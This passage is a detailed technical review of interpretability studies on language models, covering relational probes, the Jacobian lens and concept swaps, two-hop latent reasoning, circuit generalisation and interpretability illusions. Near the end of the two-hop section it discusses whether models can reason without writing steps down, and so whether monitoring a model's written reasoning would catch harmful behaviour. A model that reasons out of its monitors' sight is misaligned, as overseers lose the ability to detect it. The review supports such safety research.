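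They tested five domains: the order of mathematical variables, objects on a grid, people who follow or help each other, family trees, and metro maps. For each domain, a program generated 30 training graphs, in which relations connect a fixed number of entities from a pool of 13 names. It described each graph in 20 ways, with the sentences in random order. Related entities tend to be close together in such a description, which a probe could exploit, so the researchers listed all the entities again at the end, in a fixed order, and read the activations there.

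If *h_i* and *h_j* are the activations at two entities, the probe computes *δ_ij = B*(*h_i* − *h_j*), where *B* is a learned matrix. This vector should be longer for entities that are more steps apart in the graph. The probe also learns a prototype vector *p_r* for each relation *r*. The cosine between *δ_ij* and *p_r* should be 1 if the first entity has that relation to the second, −1 if the second has it to the first, and 0 if a different relation connects them. Training adjusts *B* and the prototypes together, separately for each layer and domain.

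On 50 new graphs per domain, the probes did best in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, around layers 12 to 15. The rank correlation with the true graph reached about 0.80 for the existence of relations and between 0.50 and 0.70 for their type. In a randomly initialised copy of the model, both scores were close to zero. In other models, scores rose with model size and the amount of pretraining.

The study provides good evidence that the structure is decodable, because the flexibility of a linear map alone can't explain these results. The plane is to the left of the ball in one graph and to the right in another, so memorising pairs of names would not help with new graphs. A linear map can send a fixed set of points anywhere, but it can rearrange them correctly for each new description only if the activations already encode the structure described.

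Family trees are a partial exception. Relation types were already fairly easy to read in the earliest layers, before the model could have done much with the description. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is probably because the names reveal gender. A probe can guess that James is a father and not a mother without using the rest of the text. Their test with new names doesn't remove this clue, because the new names, such as Victoria and William, are gendered too.

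It is less clear that the geometry belongs to the model. The training objective pushes different types of relation towards right angles, and three of the domains have only one or two types, so a linear map can easily arrange them that way. In one baseline, Diego-Simón and colleagues left the activations unchanged and trained only the prototypes. Types were then still readable for objects on a grid and for family trees, but close to chance elsewhere, and distance was little better than chance at showing whether two entities are related. This is compatible with their claim, which concerns a subspace, but it means that distance has the proposed meaning only after the map is trained to give it that meaning. By default, *B* produces 512 numbers from the 4,096 in each of Llama's activations, so it has about two million weights, which the researchers fitted to 600 descriptions. A control task with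 a different target geometry would show how easily *B* can fit other arrangements, but their baselines do not include one.

The probe's low dimension is also partly built in. About 32 dimensions gave most of the performance, and two were enough for the type of relation between variables. The researchers infer that the model represents these structures in a compact subspace. But they trained the probe to reproduce positions on a line or a grid, which need only one or two dimensions. (Family trees and metro maps have no exact layout in flat space, so for those the result is more informative.)

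The probes did much worse on larger graphs, even though the researchers trained new ones for each size. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two entities cut the score for relation type by more than half. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that the number of possible graphs grows very quickly with size, which may well explain the drop. But a newspaper article can easily mention more people than their graphs contain.

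Their intervention converts a prototype back into a direction in the model's activation space and adds it at the correct answer's token while the model answers a question about the graph. Adding the direction made the correct answer more likely and subtracting it made the answer less likely, with the largest effects in the middle layers. Simply damaging the model would probably not have produced these opposite effects. Unlike the spider swap, however, the intervention yielded no prediction of a specific wrong answer, and the researchers compared only adding and subtracting the direction. A comparison with random directions of the same length would have shown whether the effect is specific to the prototype. They also found that errors about relation type went with worse answers from the model but errors about existence did not, so the evidence that the model uses the code mostly concerns direction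 rather than distance.

The subspaces for the five domains were largely separate, although those for grids and ordered variables overlapped, so the domains do not share one code in the sense of sharing directions. Researchers can, however, fit the same kind of map in each domain. Even if we count all five as successes and treat them as random draws, the calculation for five out of five is consistent with such maps failing in up to 45% of other domains.

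### New entities and new wordings

Diego-Simón and colleagues write in their abstract that the probes generalise to "new entities and relation types". But the methods section describes new entity names and new "surface forms" of relations, and the lists in the appendix confirm that these are new wordings. "To the left of" became "leftward of", "greater than" became "larger than", and "helps" became "assists". "Offspring of", which replaces both "son of" and "daughter of" in the family trees, is the closest to a new relation, but it still describes the same tie between parent and child.

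A held-out relation is one that researchers reserve for testing and do not use to fit or choose the method, so a new wording of an old relation does not count. In the study, new wordings lowered the probes' scores modestly. New entity names lowered them considerably more, though the scores still stayed well above chance. The probes therefore depend somewhat on the 13 names they were trained on, and the study does not show how they would perform on a new relation.

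The type score can't currently be tested on a new relation because the probe has no prototype for it. But the researchers could train the probe on scenes that use only "left of" and "right of", then check whether distance also identifies objects that are above or below each other. They could also keep *B* fixed and estimate a prototype for the new relation from a few examples. Both experiments would need only small changes to the existing program.

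Diego-Simón and colleagues also ran a more naturalistic test, in which a language model described objects on a grid in more varied wording. Another version added Italian, Spanish and French. Without retraining, the probes trained on the template sentences did much better on the new descriptions than chance and than probes on an untrained model. This is a harder test of whether the probes can handle varied wording than a list of synonyms, and success in other languages makes it unlikely that they depend on particular English phrases. But the test covers only one of the five domains, uses the same relations as before, and still relies on text written to describe a given grid (model-written text also has problems of its own).

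### Four things a study can hold out

A study can cover many relations without holding any out for testing. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, started from 70 relations that models already know, such as the continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab". They fine-tuned each model on the labels for some places and tested it on others. The better a linear probe could read a relation's original answers before fine-tuning, the better the model did on that relation, with a correlation across relations of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models.

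Mehri and Schütze gave every relation its own probe and ran the final test on subjects and a template held out from fine-tuning, so success on a relation shows that the model can extend it to new subjects in a new wording. Support for the broader claim, that readable relations generalise better, depends on how many relations were tested, not on transfer from one relation to another. They compute the claim's margin of error by resampling relations, which suits a claim about relations much better than resampling subjects would. But they treat the relations as independent, although six of them concern the same pool of 300 towns.

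Zhou tested transfer between relations. A vector computed only from lists about what people eat was tried in lists about five other relations, and it came within five percentage points of vectors computed for those relations. It first had to be scaled to the typical length of the change for each new relation, so the test used one number from each held-out relation. The result supports the hypothesis that the vector represents a fact's place in the list, whatever the fact is about.

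Holding out a relation is a weak test if the training set still contains a similar one. Christ and colleagues, for example, could generate maps only for relations that resembled those they had trained on. Holding out the whole family of similar relations avoids this problem, provided the researchers also choose the layer and other settings without using data from that family. Results from one held-out family still may not generalize to others.

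| Held out | What stays the same | Claim that success supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Relation, usually wording | The finding holds for new entities in the relations tested | Mehri and Schütze: new subjects within each of 70 relations, combined with a new template |
| Wording | Relation, usually entities | The finding doesn't depend on the original phrases | Diego-Simón and colleagues: "leftward of" for "to the left of" |
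| Relation | Often the kind of entity or a shared property | The finding extends to other relations like those used for fitting | Zhou: a vector from "eats", rescaled and applied to five other relations |
| Relation family | Only the method and the fitted map or vector | The finding extends beyond the kinds of relation used for fitting; how far depends on the number of families tested | A probe fitted on four of the Polar Probe's domains and tested on the fifth, which Diego-Simón and colleagues did not try |

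## Unspoken intermediate steps in two-hop questions

A two-hop question requires an intermediate fact that the question doesn't state. For example, "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" requires identifying the animal as a spider. Researchers have used quite different tasks to test whether language models compute the intermediate fact and use it. Their results range from 70% success to no better than chance, and at least part of the difference comes from how they built the tasks.

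The 70% figure comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models that Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. A probe fitted on a short list of relations may succeed because of the particular relations chosen. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by computing their vectors from general text.

### The Jacobian lens

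Their method, the Jacobian lens, produced the word vectors used in the spider swap. Suppose we slightly change the activation *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t* in a text. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer activations at position *t* and at every later position *t′*. A Jacobian matrix gives the size of this shift. The matrix differs from text to text, because the model may use the same concept in different ways, so the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 passages that resemble the model's training text:

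*J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]*

where *E* is the average and *t′ ≥ t*. Multiplying an activation by *J_ℓ* replaces almost all the later processing with one linear step. The model's own output matrix *W_U* then turns the result into a score for each token:

*lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))*

Here *norm* rescales the vector, as the model does before its output, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Each row of *W_U J_ℓ* is the vector for one token.

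Hernandez and colleagues needed a separate averaged Jacobian for each relation, whereas the Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer for all text.

Two older methods also read words from activations. The logit lens leaves out *J_ℓ* and applies the output matrix directly, which works best in late layers. The tuned lens uses a linear map trained to predict the model's output, and it tends to give the answer before showing the intermediate step. For a prompt with the intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

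Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates: two-hop facts, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. An intermediate counted as recovered at *k* if it was among a lens's top *k* tokens at any layer, a lenient rule that helps all three lenses. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop facts and associations.

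A different score can reverse the ranking of the lenses. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* measured how well each lens recovers the model's own next token on 60 new prompts, and the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's output. They don't see this as a defect, because the vectors that best predicted the output were worse at revealing the steps before it. The GPT-2 result on next-token recovery therefore doesn't contradict their claim about intermediate steps.

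### Swaps in two-hop prompts

Let *v_s* be the vector for the original concept in a swap and *v_t* the vector for its replacement, and let *c_s* and *c_t* be the amounts of each in the activation. Writing out the swap formula given earlier shows that the activation changes by

*(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)*

The swap moves the activation in the direction from "spider" to "ant", by an amount that depends on how much more "spider" than "ant" the activation contained. If it contained little of either, the swap changes almost nothing, which may help explain why swaps worked so poorly for number words.

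For the 50 two-hop prompts mentioned earlier, Gurnee and colleagues chose each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A swap counted as successful if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

All 50 intermediates were single tokens, because the lens has no vectors for longer words or names. To get around this, the researchers had Claude write short passages that stop just before a given word, and built a vector for the word from the activations at the end. When they used these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model changed its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. They then tested 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of them with names of several tokens.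 Swaps with the original lens worked much less often on the longer names, while the new vectors worked about equally well on single-token and longer names. Testing only single-token intermediates therefore made the original method look more widely applicable than it is, although the models seem able to use concepts with longer names.

A further experiment tested how much of an intermediate's representation matters for the answer. The researchers had made a probe for each intermediate from average activations, without using the lens. For 90 two-hop prompts, they split this probe into a readable part, which a combination of 25 lens vectors could reproduce, and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. Swapping the remainder might have worked by changing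 the readable part in later layers, so the researchers repeated that swap while holding the readable part at its original values, and the success rate fell to 6%.

Most of what a probe reads may therefore have little effect on the answer. The 6% is harder to interpret than the 61%, though, because holding the readable part fixed blocks one route to the answer and also keeps the original concept in place, where it can still support the original answer. The remainder may affect the answer by a separate route that is too weak to override that support.

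### Success by category

The 192 swaps described earlier used simpler prompts than the two-hop experiment, such as "the capital of France is", which name the concept. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials (88%) for countries and in none of 48 for number words. They succeeded some of the time for months and rarely for animals, with 34 successes in 96 trials across the two. The overall success rate of 40% (76 of 192) therefore describes neither countries nor number words. The margin of error for relations in general is also far wider than 192 trials would normally give.

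When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the answer for the new concept often appeared lower in its ranking. Some swaps failed because they were too weak, since doubling the strength raised the number of successful swaps. Choosing the strength separately for each category would probably improve the results further, but would require new items for testing.

The model also may not need the representation that these swaps changed. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the tasks that a model can do without the representations their lens reads. The two-hop prompts give better evidence that the model needs such representations, since removing them sharply reduced accuracy on those prompts.

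The researchers also admit that they can't predict whether a given task will use these representations. Some of the lens's readouts make no sense to them, and even a clear one is only a list of words, which can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them.

### Passages of prose

Two experiments used longer text. In the first, on the eight passages described earlier, the swap changed the model's answers about the language but not its continuations. The researchers also inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage and asked the model whether the passage changed language. It still answered yes after they replaced "Spanish" with "French".

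The second experiment used eleven passages whose lines had a roughly constant width. The model had to continue the passage with line breaks in the right places, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. For one passage, it gave the number as "46" and the first letter as "F", for "forty-six". After the researchers replaced every number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties, these answers became "65" and "S", but the line breaks didn't move. The lens had shown no numbers while the model was continuing the text.

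Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they consider the contrast in the first experiment consistent with their theory, which separates flexible reasoning from automatic routine. The contrast is striking, but it rests on one property of text in each experiment and only nineteen passages in total.

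These tests are more natural than the two-hop prompts in that the model reads several lines of prose, but their questions are less natural. People seldom ask a model how many characters are in a line, let alone for the first letter of that number. Anthropic describes the prompt sets it released for replicating the study as synthetic. The swaps had no effect when the model continued the passage, which is the task closest to ordinary use.

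The study's most naturalistic evaluation used documents resembling the model's training text. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Over the widest range, this reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero, but in the documents it changed the model's predictions much less at most positions. In the exceptions they show, the model had to infer something from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Unspoken concepts therefore seem to matter in ordinary text, but only in some places. The removal was also a much cruder test than a swap, because it did not test for a specific wrong answer.

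Similarly, on mathematics problems, the same removal did much less harm when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. A model that writes "The animal is a spider" can read the word back from its own text. Two-hop prompts prevent this by requiring an immediate answer, so they are useful for studying hidden steps but unlike many situations in which people use these models.

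### The France and Paris shortcut

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he is persuaded by the study's main claim but considers another explanation for some of the two-hop results. In his example, "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might first identify France and then look up its capital. Or it might recognise in parallel that the question has something to do with Frenchness and that it asks for a capital, and combine the two into "Paris" without needing France as an intermediate step.

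Simple algebra shows why a swap could work in either case. Suppose the vector for "France" is *f + n*, where *f* stands for Frenchness and *n* for being a country, and the vector for "Paris" is *f + k*, where *k* stands for being a capital. With *g* for Chineseness, "China" is *g + n* and "Beijing" is *g + k*. Replacing France with China moves the activation in the direction

*(g + n) − (f + n) = g − f*

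and replacing Paris with Beijing moves it in the direction

*(g + k) − (f + k) = g − f*

The two swaps then differ only in strength. A researcher who believes they have replaced the intermediate country has also replaced the final answer.

Gurnee and colleagues had considered a related problem, that the vector for "spider" might already contain some of the vector for "8". To test this, they swapped either the intermediate or the answer over different ranges of layers. If swapping the intermediate works only because its vector contains the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap instead took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both forms of the shortcut.

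It is good evidence that the shortcut doesn't explain the typical result. But the comparison covers only successful swaps on Sonnet 4.5, and a median may not show whether the two swaps work at the same depth on a minority of prompts, or whether those prompts are mostly about capitals.

An arithmetic example is harder to explain in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has the intermediates 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the model's top answer to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The answer depended on which intermediate 63 replaced, so the vector for 63 can't simply have contained it. On Opus 4.5, they also altered the intermediates without using the lens, by adding differences between average activations. This worked at about 71% of the model's depth for 21 and 79% for 42, close to where the lens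 had first shown each number. These results are detailed evidence of computation in steps, though they come from a single problem.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They averaged the Jacobian over 25 passages instead of 1,000 and wrote new test sets suited to what Qwen could do. They measured the effect of each swap by the change in the probability of the new correct answer, which can detect effects too small to change the model's top answer.

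| Test | Result on Qwen | Nanda's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping | |
| Typos | Replicated | |
| Associations | Low scores, but he counts it as replicated | The test set allowed only one correct answer |
| Holding a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success | |
| Reporting a concept after a swap | Weak positive effect | |
| Two-hop facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always did better | The facts were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris |
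| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed | Possibly mistakes in the replication, or a weaker model |

The two-hop result matters most for the claim about intermediate steps. Swapping the intermediate had some effect, which could have looked like a modest success without the answer swap as a comparison. With it, the result can be explained without an intermediate step. Nanda's explanation is plausible, and the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined, but he offered the explanation after seeing the result. Qwen might also answer two-hop questions differently from Claude, or the lens might find Qwen's intermediates less accurately.

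Researchers could separate these possibilities by using relations for which the shortcut is unlikely to work. A fixed shift such as "add *k* to get the capital" works only if every subject has a different answer. If adding the same vector to "dog" and "cat" gave "four" in both cases, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" would have to be the same. The number of legs on an animal and the continent a country is in are therefore better tests than the capital of a country. Even then, the vector for "spider" may contain a little of "8", so the comparison by depth is still necessary.

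The best choice might be a relation that is also hard for linear maps to approximate. Company CEOs had some of the lowest scores for linear maps, but their names usually take several tokens. Currencies are more practical because linear maps did much worse on them than on capitals, many countries share a currency, and most currencies have short names. Researchers could also keep the first hop the same and change only the second, by asking for either the capital or the currency of the country that makes champagne. If Qwen works out the country, replacing France with Japan should change both answers, and at an earlier depth than replacing the answer. If it relies on the shortcut, the swap should work much better for capitals, a difference that would be hidden by reporting only an average over the two relations.

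Arithmetic should separate the explanations even better, but the arithmetic result did not replicate on Qwen. Nanda acknowledges that a test set has to suit the model's ability. Questions easy enough for a weaker model to answer in one pass may also be easy enough to answer by a shortcut.

### Two invented facts, or one

Even a perfect swap experiment on real facts leaves some doubt about how the model normally finds the answer, because its training text may have contained the complete answer to the two-hop question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites evidence that such memorisation explains much, though not all, of models' success when they answer without a chain of thought (written intermediate steps). It also cites a study that found both genuine two-hop circuits and shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

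To rule out memorised answers, the researchers taught models invented facts. A program generated 693 chains in which one fictional character is married to another, who was born in a fictional city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models learned the two facts in separate documents, with 30 wordings for each question. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer. The researchers then asked that question about the other 243 chains.

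The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which was about the same as for an answer taken at random from another question.

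One possible reason for the failure is that a model can use the second fact only if it is stored in a later layer than the first. This could not explain complete failure, because if facts were scattered at random across layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the first facts into the early layers of Llama and the second facts into later ones, and accuracy barely improved. They also trained the model to represent the intermediate person at layer 10. It learned to do so for the chains in training but not for new ones, so this experiment can't show whether representing the intermediate person would have been enough to answer new questions.

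Llama did answer some of the questions correctly when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document. It may have learned to connect Russ with Showing directly, since the two names appeared together. It also answered some correctly without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated chains, but there it could look both facts up in the prompt.

The most informative success combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked for the language's release year. No document on the internet could have connected Nadia with that year. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, Llama knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without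 writing out any steps, compared with the roughly 65% expected if it always combined the facts it knew, so it can combine facts this way but does so unreliably.

Balesni and colleagues don't know why models can combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. They suggest that training on separate facts may teach the model to produce "Hay" as an answer in a form it can't use to start another lookup, but they point out that a general difference between invented and real facts doesn't explain why a mixture of the two works. They ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of several wordings as explanations. However, the experiments also used different relations. The success with one invented fact covers many chains of relations, but the failure with two was shown only for the chain from spouse to place of birth and might not hold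 for others.

Newer models may also do better than those from 2024. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of physics Nobel Prize winners by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. This shows that it can do several lookups in a row without writing anything down. But according to the post, the model needs no knowledge for this, because it only has to match strings in the tables. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that it can combine facts from memory.

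A synthetic task can therefore understate or overstate an ability. Someone who tested only pairs of invented facts would conclude that the models can't reason in two steps without writing, and could cite that as a reason to treat the written reasoning of AI systems as a complete record. Someone who used only countries and capitals, with no answer swap for comparison, might credit a model with an intermediate step it never takes. Balesni and colleagues warn about both errors. They suggest that tests on complete tasks instead of trivia may be needed to learn whether monitoring a model's written reasoning would catch harmful behaviour, which is the question that matters for safety.

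Researchers could combine the two approaches to test the narrower claim about intermediate concepts. The swaps on Claude change the intermediate directly, but the real facts may have appeared together in its training data. The invented facts rule that out, but the 20% figure is based only on Llama's answers, so it doesn't show whether Llama represented Scala as an intermediate step. Researchers could teach a model about Nadia's favourite language and then replace its representation of Scala with that of Python while it answers the question about the release year. If it gave Python's release year, memorisation could not explain the result. A fixed shift like the one between France and Paris could not explain it either, because languages released in the same year would all need the same vector.

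## What happened when findings were moved from templates to natural text

Studies of two-hop questions reached different conclusions depending on how researchers built the questions. Researchers have also tested other findings about language models on prompts or texts that the original studies had not used. A finding holds if the explanation also predicts what the model does with the new material. It narrows if the explanation was right for the original material but needs a restriction or an addition elsewhere. Sometimes the new material overturns the finding by showing that the original description was wrong.

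Only a few of these tests used natural text. Most replaced one set of templates with another or made the problems longer. That is a weaker test, but it still changed several findings.

### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) described the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for the indirect object task, which involves completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The "wild" in the title refers to the model, which had learned from ordinary web text, but the prompts came from 15 templates. Mueller and colleagues later included the task in their benchmark.

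*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) summarises the proposed algorithm in three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. Some of the circuit's 26 attention heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Inhibition heads at the end of the prompt use this information to turn the name-mover heads' attention away from John, and the name-mover heads then copy the name they still attend to, Mary.

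Nainani and colleagues tested the algorithm by inserting "Mary was happy" before the part in which John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so the second step should remove both and leave nothing to output. Another version mentions Mary three times. If the circuit suppresses the most repeated name, it should output "John" for this version.

They generated 200 prompts of each kind and scored each prompt by the log-probability of "Mary" minus that of "John". A score of 2.12 means that the model assigns "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John".

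| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model does worse on the new prompts but still rates the right name as more likely. Oddly, the original circuit does better on them than the whole model, scoring 2.6 times as high when the name Mary appears three times.

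This happens because researchers test a circuit by keeping its connections and replacing everything else with average values. In the original prompts only John occurs twice, so the circuit's repetition detectors have a connection from the second "John" and from no other word. In the new prompts Mary also occurs twice, but the test blocks that information. The circuit detects only John's repetition, suppresses John, and gets the right answer without having to distinguish between two repeated names. In the full model, one inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The original prompts could not have exposed this problem because they repeat only one name.

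Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts with the original method. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 or 20 more connections from the extra mentions of Mary. The enlarged circuits reproduce 77% and 79% of the model's score. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of the heads.

The three-step algorithm did less well. The model detects both repetitions, and "remove any name that occurs more than once" doesn't explain how it selects which name to suppress. Nainani and colleagues offer a partial explanation and leave a fuller one to later work. One early head mostly attends to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is Mary. The algorithm may still be right for prompts that repeat only one name.

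### Shared heads and different signals

A model can use the same attention heads in different ways for two prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, including the information that passes between heads.

Their method starts from the score that determines how much a head at position *d* attends to position *s*. In simplified form, the score is *x_dᵀ Ω x_s*, where *x_d* and *x_s* are the activations at the two positions and *Ω* is a fixed matrix for that head. A standard decomposition splits *Ω* into pairs of directions. Whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal. The method removes the most influential signals one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold, then traces each removed signal back to its source. It needs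 no counterfactual prompt, so the choice of counterfactual can't limit what it finds.

Franco and colleagues applied the method to indirect object prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They treated each connection, together with its direction, as one part of a circuit, and measured the distance between two circuits as one minus the share of parts they have in common. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clean groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they formed more groups, which followed the wording.

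In GPT-2, the difference between the groups can be partly explained. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is "Kelly", the second of two names. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and a name-mover head uses this signal to find the name. When the answer is the first name, this signal would point to the wrong one, and the same name-mover head instead receives more general signals about repeated structure. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would show the shared head but hide the difference in the signals it receives.

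The result is compatible with the reuse of heads that Nainani and colleagues found, because whether two prompts use "the same circuit" depends on whether we compare the components or the signals they communicate. In a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese similarly shared components and some signals, while other signals were language-specific. Circuits for more closely related languages were also more alike, with a correlation of 0.83 or 0.88 depending on the measure of relatedness. But four languages provide only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call this finding suggestive.

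The circuits in this study come from templates, but the descriptions of the signals come from natural text. For each signal, the researchers found passages in a large text collection where the signal was strong and asked a language model what those passages had in common. They then checked whether the description fitted those passages better than random ones. It reliably did for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

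*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reversed the usual order by fitting on more natural wording first. It used 165 natural sentence frames to find the subspace that carries the choice between the two names in several models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen2.5. It then tested the subspace on 27 new frames with 40 new names, and on the 15 original templates. In one comparison, removing the subspace lowered the score from 1, which is perfect, to between 0.52 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Removing a random subspace left the score at 1. Fitting on many frames makes the subspace less likely to depend on a few wordings, but a frame with slots for two names is still a template, and every frame tests the same task.

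### Copy suppression on web text

The indirect object circuit also contains heads that lower the probability of the right name, which seems to hurt the model's performance on the original prompts. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on web text and found that it usefully reduces the model's tendency to copy earlier words. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's probability.

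If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head makes that word less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, a model that tends to repeat recent words might give "love" too high a probability, and a head of this kind would lower it. In the indirect object task, earlier heads predict "Mary", which has already occurred, so the head suppresses it as it would in other text, even though repeating the earlier word is correct in this task.

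McDougall and colleagues also concluded that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. To measure this, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the whole head.

The copy-suppression figure measures something different from the 90% of the model's score that the indirect object circuit reproduces on its own prompts. The circuit result covers many heads on one kind of sentence, while the copy-suppression result covers one head on the varied text that the model learned from, including whatever else the head does there. It is less informative about how the model completes any particular task, but a much more reliable guide to what the head is for. It also shows that about a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, which prompts built around copy suppression could not have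 revealed.

### The BERT illusion

Natural text can also mislead when it all comes from one source. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for a theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) applied this method to BERT, an earlier language model, using several datasets. For the same neuron, the top sentences from one dataset often had a clear theme, but those from another had a different one.

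Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds to both song titles and legal terms. In a collection of music reviews, the sentences that activate it most will all mention songs, and in a collection of contracts they will all contain legal terms. A researcher who studied only one collection would find a convincing pattern and have no reason to suspect the other, even after adding more text of the same kind.

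Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow slices of English that common text collections cover. They found the same illusion in combinations of neurons. Their result overturns the claim that a neuron showing the illusion stands for one simple concept, and it comes from sentences that nobody wrote for the experiment. Natural sentences from a single source can mislead in the same way as a template, by covering too little of English. The signal descriptions for the indirect object circuits have this weakness to a lesser degree, since they also rely on the strongest examples from one collection, but that collection is broad.

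### Simplified models and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a model's activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most. Studying the simplified model seems safe if it makes the same predictions as the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the two models still agree on unfamiliar inputs.

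One study trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "[()]{}", with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The task was to predict the right closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The tests used arrangements seen in training but with different bracket types, new arrangements, and deeper nesting than in training. Accuracy was perfect on the familiar arrangements, almost perfect on the new ones, and about 75% on the deeper ones.

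Friedman and colleagues then reduced the vectors that determine attention in the model's second layer from 32 dimensions to as few as four. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect. This may be because the researchers chose the dimensions using a sample of 1,000 training strings. A direction that hardly varies in that sample would be among the first removed, even if the model needs it for other strings.

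Another simplification made the opposite error. It replaced the model's attention, which can spread over several brackets, with attention to only the highest-scoring bracket, and it did slightly better than the original model on deeper nesting. An explanation based on it would therefore have predicted correct answers where the real model fails, which is worrying for anyone who uses explanations to anticipate failures.

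The researchers repeated the experiment with larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models again matched the originals less well on the unfamiliar code. The gap was larger for predictions that require precise use of one feature, such as matching brackets, and smaller where several nearby clues help. Such clues often help in ordinary text, so an explanation can do well there on average and still be wrong about the mechanism it describes.

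### Lists of bound entities

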